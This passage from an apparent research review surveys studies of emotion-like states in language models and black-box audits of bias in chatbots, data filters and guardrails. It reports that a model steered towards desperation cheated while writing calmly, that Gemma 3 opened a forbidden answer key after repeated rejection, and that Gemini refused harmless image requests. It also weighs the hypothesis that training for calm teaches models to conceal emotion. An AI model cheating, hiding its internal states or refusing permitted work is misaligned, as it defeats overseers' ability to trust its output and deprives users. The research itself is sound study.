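A base model may have the structure but make little use of it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studied directions for pleasant and unpleasant states in OLMo models at different stages of training. According to the summary in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the directions hardly changed between stages, but in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the base model's choices barely depended on them, and the dependence appeared during preference training. This resembles Itzhak and colleagues' finding that cognitive biases were faint in base models and clear after tuning.

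Finished models often write less emotionally than people do. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four now-old models about 23,000 posts and comments on climate change from Twitter and Reddit. The models either continued each text as if they were its author or replied to it, and a classifier labelled the emotions. When Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, only 34% of the continuations were also angry, and many of the others were neutral. When it replied to comments, more than half of its replies were neutral, whatever emotion the comment expressed. The continuations are the fairer test because people don't always answer anger with anger, and the study had no human replies for comparison.

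Xu and colleagues found that all four models' texts were less intensely angry than the original Reddit comments, yet they also say that the overall proportion of anger rose in every case, which is hard to reconcile. They could not tell whether pretraining or later training caused the general shift towards neutral. Claude's more subdued profile after alignment training makes later training a plausible cause, but they tested no base models.

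### Gemma's breakdowns

Alignment training can also make a model's replies more emotional. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. A language model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. By the eighth reply, Gemma 3 27B wrote things like "I give up" in capitals, followed by rows of sad faces. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also expressed distress but stayed coherent. Models from other companies scored 5 or higher less than 1% of the time.

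The team gave base and alignment-trained models the first 20 tokens of a reply and scored the continuations for frustration to see where the difference came from. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike. After alignment training, Gemma continued neutral openings with high frustration 6% of the time, up from 2% for its base model, while Qwen and OLMo never did. All three had presumably learned about despair from human text, but only Gemma's later training made the assistant more prone to it.

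Soligo and colleagues collected calm answers by adding reassurance to the prompts, and paired 280 of them with frustrated answers to the same puzzles. One round of preference training on these pairs, with the reassurance removed from the prompts, cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. The effect carried over to ordinary factual and opinion questions, and scores on mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall. Fine-tuning on calm examples alone failed. The calm answers were not always very calm; one that scored 0 for frustration includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." The team could not try this training on Gemini because outsiders can't retrain it.

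### Whether training for calm teaches concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express an emotion, such as distress, may leave the internal representation in place and teach the model to hide it. Anthropic's summary of the paper calls this "a form of learned deception". The team adds that learning to hide emotion might lead to other kinds of secrecy, much as training a model on bad car advice also affected its answers about crime.

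This is a hypothesis, since Sofroniew and colleagues did not train any model to suppress emotion. Their best support for it is that when they turned up "desperate", the model cheated while its text read as composed. This shows that an internal emotion can affect behaviour without appearing in the text, but not that training produces such a gap. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) offers an analogy, though it tested instructions rather than training. When a prompt told models to avoid a concept, they rarely mentioned it, but it remained active inside them and their text stayed closer to it than text written without the ban.

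Soligo and colleagues had raised the same worry a month earlier and tested it on their calmer Gemma. They first repeated the preference training on only some of the model's layers. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. Training the layers after the 40th did little, though it should have been enough if the training had changed only the wording. They then estimated emotion in the middle layers from how strongly the model leaned towards 1,200 emotion words. In frustrated conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one.

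So in this case the internal signs fell along with the outward ones. But the second measure has a weakness, because it estimates emotion from the words a model is likely to use, and the preference training had discouraged exactly those words. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable independent standard for hidden emotion.

The retrained model could still produce distress. When the team started it partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher, fewer than for the original Gemma and about the same as for the base model. The retraining may have removed the distress that Gemma's alignment training added but not the distress that came from pretraining. By the tests used for stereotypes, this is suppression, though an unusually deep kind. It is hard to see how training could remove the distress completely, since a model that predicts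 text well has to be able to continue a distressed text.

Jhaveri and colleagues came closest to testing concealment directly in October 2026, also with Gemma 3 27B. They rejected its answers seven times, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening an answer key it had been told not to read. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Probes for frustration and desperation, trained on unrelated text, helped predict which conversations would end in misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in the model's writing did not.

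Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned five versions of the model, for instance on its own correct solutions to maths problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. A calmer model writes calmer replies, which become part of the conversation it reads, so lower probe readings might only reflect the text. To rule this out, they gave every version the same conversations, which the original model had produced. All five still had lower probe readings and misbehaved less. With neutral narration, misbehaviour fell from 65% to 48%.

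This suggests that calm training changes more than tone. Partial concealment is still possible, because rejection had raised the desperation reading by 1.42 standard deviations and the five fine-tuned versions lowered it by only 0.15 to 0.43. Most of the improvement was also general, since these models behaved better after neutral conversations too. Only two versions reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both had become worse at correcting errors. None of the five was trained with a penalty on emotional language, which is the kind of training the warning is mainly about.

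The same study weakens the link between Claude and other models. Steering Gemma towards desperation lowered its misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction. Jhaveri and colleagues used small amounts of steering and consider the result weak evidence against a causal role.

Both tests therefore showed internal change where the hypothesis predicts concealment, but both used the same model. Soligo and colleagues suggest that Gemma, whose breakdowns are so incoherent, may be unable to control what it reveals, and that more capable models could be different. Nobody has yet published an experiment that penalises a stronger model for emotional language and then checks whether its internal readings, its behaviour and its honesty on other subjects change together.

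### Choosing text that shows composure

As an alternative, Sofroniew and colleagues propose shaping emotional patterns in pretraining by choosing text in which people cope well with setbacks and stay calm under pressure. Some of it could feature AI systems, or Claude by name. This would change the reactions a model expects after failure, without trying to keep it from learning about despair. They have not tested the proposal. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems made their models choose fewer harmful actions.

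Gemma's base model was no more prone to distress than rival base models. The difference emerged in alignment training, so better pretraining text would not have prevented it. The text would also need to be chosen carefully, because the steering experiments linked calm and warmth to flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues would aim for the manner of a trusted adviser, who can disagree kindly. A corpus for that purpose would need characters who stay composed while telling someone they are wrong.

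## Tests of finished chatbots for open and hidden bias

Companies keep the parameters and training text of their best-known chatbots secret, so outsiders can test them for bias only by sending prompts and studying the answers. Well-chosen prompts can reveal biases that a direct question would miss.

### Pairs, associations and stories

The most direct method uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, like the mortgage applications that Agarwal and colleagues gave to four models. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers send each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

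Word association tests, like the one in which GPT-4 wrote "white" beside pleasant words, can detect leanings too weak to change a decision, though a word such as "black" may have a second meaning that affects the result. In open-ended tests, the chatbot writes thousands of stories and researchers count which traits appear together. The researchers don't need to guess the stereotype in advance, but they need a large sample. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), divides indirect tests in much the same way, into word association, generated text and decisions.

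None of these methods can trace a bias to particular training text. A chatbot's answer depends on pretraining, alignment training, instructions the company adds to each prompt and, in a search engine, the web pages the model has just retrieved. If rival companies' models share a stereotype, it could plausibly come from human writing, but it could also come from the similar alignment methods the companies use. Comparing a model with an earlier version, or comparing its answers in different languages, gives better clues about the source.

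### A dialect as the only cue

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used pairs of texts that differed only in dialect. *Nature* published the study that August. The team paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with translations into standard American English. They put each version into an unfinished sentence like 'A person who says "..." tends to be' and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race.

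For each adjective $x$, they averaged the logarithm of a ratio over all $n$ pairs:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in dialect})}{P(x\mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}$$

The score would be 0 if the dialect made no difference to the probability of "lazy" and 0.69 if it doubled that probability in every pair.

The team tested 12 versions of five models, all now old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt mentioned African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have used similar lists of adjectives to record Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933. The models' hidden associations most resembled the 1933 results and were even more negative.

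The dialect also affected decisions. The models linked its speakers to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or against any departure from standard English could explain the results, and concluded that neither could.

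Larger models understood the dialect better but held stronger hidden prejudices against its speakers. To study human feedback, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. They rated the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| Adjectives linked to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

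The gap between open and hidden prejudice grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points, because the open associations improved while the hidden ones barely changed. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they also argue that prejudice against the dialect is a different kind of bias from prejudice against African Americans as a named group. If so, the training may have reduced one bias and missed the other. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in ways other than human feedback.

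### Choosing between two people

In a 2025 PNAS study, Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes, using more than 33,000 prompts. The models showed biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes. Race produced the strongest effects, while associations with gay people were favourable. Larger models tended to show stronger associations, but their decisions were no more biased than smaller models' decisions. The models refused about a fifth of the decision tasks.

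The decision tests detected bias partly because they made the model choose between two people. When GPT-4 judged people one at a time, in 70 yes-or-no decisions, its answers hardly differed between groups. A model that has to recommend one candidate as an executive and the other as a secretary can't treat both alike in a single answer, so even a slight bias shows. Forcing a choice can also exaggerate the bias, just as software that always picks the most probable word calls every nurse "she".

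Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested this with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the dialect versions less favorably than the standard ones when given the tweets separately, and even less favorably when given both together. When recruiters use a model to rank applicants, it also compares them side by side.

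The bias increased when the team also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found that naming African Americans made the associations more positive. The two results are compatible if guardrails respond to the name of a racial group but not to the name of a dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The gap in scores shrank for several traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. By the definitions used here, the training suppressed some of the bias, but it's not certain that it removed any.

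### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai and colleagues' word test on models from 2024 and 2025. They used 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study, and ran each test with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum:

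| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

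Reasoning reduced bias most for words linking race with guilt, a stereotype widely recognised as harmful. It made almost no difference for "dark" and "light" skin, words that also have innocent meanings. Nor did it weaken other learned associations, such as the one between the neutral word "cause" and the words "damage" and "illness", which often appear near it. This suggests that reasoning gives a guardrail more opportunity to act when the model recognises a stereotype, much as Sun and colleagues found when they made a model more aware of race. The association itself is probably still there, since it returns when reasoning is off.

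Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, replaced the names of groups with facts that imply them. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question about a "Muslim" or a man called Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about someone who prays five times a day. The team collected 140 such cues, asked 110 people which group each suggested, and kept the 60 on which they largely agreed. They then put the cues into questions whose correct answer is "unknown". In this table, bias runs from −1 to 1, with positive scores for stereotyped answers:

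| Model | "Unknown", group named | "Unknown", group implied | Bias, group named | Bias, group implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the questions contained irrelevant facts, such as who had a blue pen, the open models answered correctly at least 93% of the time, so the cues caused the guesses. GPT-5-mini also guessed often, but its guesses followed the stereotype no more than they did when the question named the group. The test of the three commercial models used only 600 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

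Among the open models, implied caste produced the most bias, with an average score of 0.60. Gender bias, which researchers have studied most, was the lowest. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt cut the overall average from 0.31 to 0.06, but the score for caste was still 0.23.

Models have not improved comparably on dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 short texts in standard and African American English and had 19 models, including GPT-5, answer yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 were less likely to call the dialect version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to call its writer hireable, by an average of 31 points. The hiring judgments are harder to excuse as mere predictions of how employers would react than the judgments of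 professionalism are. Törnberg left out refusals, which made up much of the missing data for the Gemini models, so the results may not fully describe how those models treat the dialect.

The gap between open and hidden bias has therefore narrowed for some commercial models and some cues. The scores aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024, because each team used different questions, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

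### Counting stereotypes in 650,000 stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes without choosing them in advance. Most of the team works for Giskard, which sells tests of AI systems and so has an interest in finding faults. The team published the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results.

The team prompted 23 models to write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one of 79 traits for the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model supplied all other details. This produced 2,844 stories per model in each language. Three language models then labeled the character's other traits in each story.

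To find stereotypes, the team calculated how much more common a trait $b$ became when the prompt specified trait $a$:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

They kept a link if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, meaning the trait was at least twice as common as usual. This rule makes stereotypes about common traits hard to detect. If 88% of a model's fictional nurses were women, the link would count only if women made up 44% or less of the comparison characters.

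The method produced 1,580 different links. Many were harmless, such as old people being retired. The team asked 247 people in the UK to rate whether links reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each link, and it counted as harmful if their median rating was at least 4 out of 5. A link could count as harmful even if it reflected a real statistical pattern, because the raters judged harm, not accuracy. About 90% of the raters were white, and they may have missed stereotypes that people in other countries would recognise.

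Every model produced harmful links, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside roughly 200 harmless ones. Twelve models tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance, and all 23 put non-binary characters in the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on the standard Bias Benchmark for QA, so a nearly perfect score on that test is weak evidence that a model's stories are free of bias.

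Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026) present the result in *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, on Giskard's website. The headline is accurate, but one harmful link among thousands of stories would be enough for a model to count, so the number of links per model is more informative.

About half of the models' harmful links appeared in no more than two languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful links. Some stereotypes appeared in all ten languages, including the link between women and administrative jobs. Prompts in a language also tended to produce more harmful links about minorities among its speakers.

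This is some of the better outside evidence that stereotypes come from pretraining text, because alignment training mostly in English is unlikely to teach a model separate prejudices in Dutch and Hindi. But the study probably overstates the differences between languages, because each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language. If 10% of all characters were poor but 20% of immigrants were, a model would write about seven stories with poor immigrants out of 36, instead of the usual four. Even without a stereotype, chance would produce seven or more about 6% of the time, so the same stereotype could easily pass the statistical test in one language and fail it in another.

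Studies also disagree about whether bias is worse in languages with less training text. Le Jeune and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of harmful links and the amount of training text in a language. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), which had models write debates, reports that bias rose sharply in languages with less text. StereoTales included no sub-Saharan African or Southeast Asian languages, which may explain part of the difference. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* reports that the word test with "transgender" and "cisgender" gave biased results in both languages tested, English and Spanish.

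The 23 models also rated how harmful the links were. Their ratings broadly agreed with people's (a correlation of 0.62), but they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, religion and immigration, and slightly overestimated the harm of gender stereotypes. Companies that use models to judge other models' answers may therefore overlook some of the stereotypes that appear most often in the stories.

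### Corrections that add a bias

Developers can also overcorrect for a bias. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and got pictures that included Black and Asian soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in a company blog post that developers had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Varying sex and race makes sense for a request like "a nurse", which leaves them open, but who served in the German army is a matter of historical fact.

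Instructions to a model may have to be specific for a similar reason. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to write diverse and inclusive characters, the number of harmful links stayed about the same, but it fell when they told the models to avoid stereotypes.

Törnberg found a possible overcorrection in hiring. He put different first names into 211 short biographies and asked the 19 models about each person. Every model was more likely to call someone hireable if the name was Arab or Black than if it was white, by an average of 7.6 percentage points for Arab names and 3.1 for Black names. Studies in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers usually find the opposite. But 18 of the models were less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. Writing in African American English also lowered a person's hireability ratings.

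Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that outsiders test most often. That is plausible, though he had no base models for comparison. Most of the other effects of names were small. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the difference averaged 1.2 points and was statistically significant in only one model.

Vedula and colleagues also report overcorrection. When a text named people's regions and gave enough information to answer the question, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias score of −0.50 for region, which they interpret as choosing answers that contradict the stereotype. This interpretation is doubtful. If the correct answers had been split evenly between fitting and contradicting the stereotype, at least a quarter of the model's answers about region would have to be wrong, but its average accuracy on such questions was 97% across six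 categories. More likely, the correct answers themselves often contradicted the stereotype.

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4 dilemmas in which violence against one person could prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 judged the violence far more acceptable if the attacker was a woman or the victim was a man. The difference mostly disappeared for violence less central to debates about gender equality. This makes a general protectiveness towards women a less likely explanation, since it should have appeared in every scenario.

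They also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT often cast women in traditionally male occupations and still cast them in traditionally female ones. A correction in only one direction makes more engineers female while leaving nurses female. But neither result shows that alignment training caused the imbalance. People write differently about violence against women and violence against men, so GPT-4 could have learned its judgements in pretraining. Gemini's pictures are the only case here that the developer has explained.

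### Evidence from real use

The main weakness of these studies is that nobody's job, loan or freedom depended on the answers. The only evidence in Hofmann and colleagues' trials was a tweet, and Bai and colleagues had the models invent the candidates. Törnberg's test is closer to practice, because researchers do use language models to label texts, but he wrote the texts himself. Such tests show that a cue can change an answer, but not how often it does so when a real job application also contains qualifications, experience and references.

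In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took real requests to ChatGPT, varied the user's name, and used another language model to compare the replies. That model classified fewer than 1% of the differences as reflecting a harmful stereotype, with the highest rates in tasks such as writing stories. This is reassuring about names, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and developers are more likely to have checked names than any other cue. The result may not hold for users who write in a dialect.

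In August 2026, a case emerged in a widely used product, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) linked the case to StereoTales. After a post on Reddit, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, searched for "I'm alone with an African". They got a summary with advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. Euronews (2026) reported that results varied sharply by nationality, and that the summary for a search about a Briton suggested making tea. In France, Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, extended the test and reported racist biases in ChatGPT and Claude as well.

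In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) used paired prompts and got a hostile answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus. Other users reported similar answers about other groups. A few searches can't show how large a bias is, and Mitra points out that results can depend on place, time and user, and that the software may also choose among possible answers at random.

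Google agreed the results were wrong but said the warnings were not unique to any one group, according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, adds that Google blamed a safety flag set off by the word "alone". If so, a guardrail helped produce the offensive answers, though the flag by itself doesn't explain why the query about a Briton returned an answer about tea.

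Searches about nationalities began to return neutral answers within days. Google could hardly have retrained the model on cleaner text in that time, so it presumably adjusted a guardrail. A search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning.

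## Tests of the filters and guardrails themselves

Google blamed its warnings about foreigners on a safety flag triggered by the word "alone". A single word can also cause a data filter to make a mistake, but such mistakes are harder to notice because users never see the text that a developer removed before training. To find them, researchers run the filters on ordinary web pages and check which text the filters remove and which they keep.

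### How data filters choose what to drop

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports to learn how developers keep harmful text out of training data. They found eight kinds of method, including starting from trusted sources such as Wikipedia and blocking whole websites. They then rebuilt seven filters of the three kinds that outsiders can most easily reproduce: blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers.

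A blocklist filter drops any text that contains a listed word. C4, the web collection that Li and colleagues used as clean text, was filtered with the Shutterstock list, which contains mostly sexual words. Another list, Hatebase, targets racist and misogynist terms. Its five most frequent matches on the web included "slave" and "married to", so a filter that uses it can drop history lessons and wedding notices.

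A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, then scores new text. The developer sets a threshold and drops any text that scores above it. Lowering this threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text.

A filter's classifier can pick up flaws from the labelled comments used to train it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, explain that abusive comments often name the groups they attack, so a classifier may learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. They also cite a dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

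Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality classifier, a type of filter that doesn't screen for harm, to keep pages resembling Wikipedia. They trained it on 50,000 Wikipedia documents and 50,000 random web documents. For a second version, they replaced Wikipedia with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

The survey found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Their developers may still have filtered the text, and Anthropic has since published its work on removing weapons knowledge. But outsiders can test only the filters they can obtain or rebuild.

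### How false alarms shrink a group's share

A filter can be equally good at catching hateful text about two groups and still remove a much larger share of the text about one of them. In an invented example, a corpus has 900,000 documents about group A and 100,000 about group B. For each group, 5% of the documents are hateful, and the filter catches 80% of those. But it also drops 2% of the harmless documents about group A and 20% of those about group B.

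If $h$ is the hateful share of a group's documents, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of the group's documents that survives is

$$k=h(1-c)+(1-h)(1-f)$$

This gives 94.1% for group A and 77% for group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Hateful documents dropped | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless documents dropped | 17,100 | 19,000 |
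| Documents left | 846,900 | 77,000 |
| Hateful share of what is left | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Group B's share of the corpus falls from 10% to 8.3%. Of the documents about B that the filter drops, 83% are harmless, because even a fairly accurate filter can drop mostly harmless text when hateful text is rare. Losing so much harmless text also leaves the remaining text about B slightly more hateful than the remaining text about group A.

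### Whose text the filters drop

To measure real losses, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They picked out the names of people and looked up their gender and origin in a public database. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions, only 21.5% of them of women. This table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed:

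| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
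| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Under each of the five filters that target harmful text, one of the two groups of women lost the most, but the effect on the whole corpus is small. By these figures, the Shutterstock list lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality classifier, which doesn't target harmful text, changes women's share the most, raising it to 24.7%.

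Developers probably wanted some of this loss. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not in the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't have people judge the dropped sentences, so their figures measure lost representation rather than how often the filters removed sentences by mistake. They also counted only named people, so a sentence about "a Muslim woman" would not be included.

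The filters often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The quality classifiers left text with a larger share of flagged sentences than before. The OpenWebText version dropped 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the other filters had flagged. This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues got more toxic output from models trained on quality-filtered text.

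Filters often remove text in African American English at a higher rate than other text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. A classifier found 447,032 documents in the dialect in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in C4. The blocklist removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. In a separate test of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, 13 were more likely to drop text in the dialect than text in standard English.

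The 37% is a rough figure because the classifier often mistook other text for the dialect. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, and many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Of the documents in filtered C4 that did have such features, the speakers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. Loosening the filter would therefore add more text in the dialect, but that text might not accurately reflect how people speak. The losses can carry over to the trained model. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies in which removing toxic training text marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities.

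### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

In June 2026, a larger team that included Stranisci and Hardmeier tested data filters and guardrails together in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). The filters were the two blocklists, the FastText classifier from the Dolma training corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were MD-Judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, all language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The test sentences came from Common Crawl documents that mention a gender or a region of origin.

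MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. Of the data filters, only the Shutterstock list agreed much with the guardrails, at 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard.

The team concludes that blocklisted words are strongly associated with the guardrails' decisions. That doesn't prove the words caused the decisions, since the guardrails also screen for sexual content, which usually contains sexual words. Paired texts are a better test. Hartmann and colleagues swapped only the name of the group in their 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, and found that the services often relied on words such as "black".

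Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the data filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a film review that praised a drag queen character. One student objected that removing a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts would deprive people of health information.

These percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The team deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so at least one system had to be wrong about each. The students also judged whether to remove text from a training corpus, whereas guardrails screen what a chatbot handles. A developer might reasonably keep a sentence in the corpus but block it in the chatbot. The two students agreed with each other on 85% of their judgements, or 0.46 on a scale where 0 means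 chance agreement.

The systems also flagged some groups more than others. This table gives the percentage of sentences flagged:

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase list | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
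| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The rates are high because the team calculated them only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one data filter had flagged, so the 77% figure for the Shutterstock list doesn't apply to all sentences about transgender people. The comparison also includes both harmless and harmful sentences, so it doesn't measure how much of each gap comes from false alarms.

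The largest gap concerned Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned the region, compared with 26.2% of those about other regions. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences. Rates this close to 100% suggest that many of these sentences were alike, perhaps copies of the same advertisement. If so, they are weak evidence of how the systems treat Central Americans in general.

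### What gets through

To look for harm that the data filters had missed, the team ran the guardrails on 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. MD-Judge put 2,948 of them, or 1.1%, in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which includes hate speech. Llama Guard cited privacy in a third of its "unsafe" verdicts, or somewhere between 1,300 and 3,700 sentences. None of the four data filters was designed to detect private information.

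Those counts depend on the guardrails being right, but the students disagreed with about nine in ten of the guardrails' flags. If the guardrails are mostly wrong about flagged text, the team can't also rely on them to measure what the filters missed. The real number of missed sentences could be much lower, or higher if the guardrails missed some too. Some misses are real, though, such as an advertisement for sex webcams that all four filters passed and at least one student would have removed for objectifying the performers.

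Hartmann and colleagues compared the decisions of moderation tools with human labels. On a set of mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, the Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Google's moderation service made the opposite error, flagging 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people even though half of the 400 were harmless.

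### Reweighting what is left

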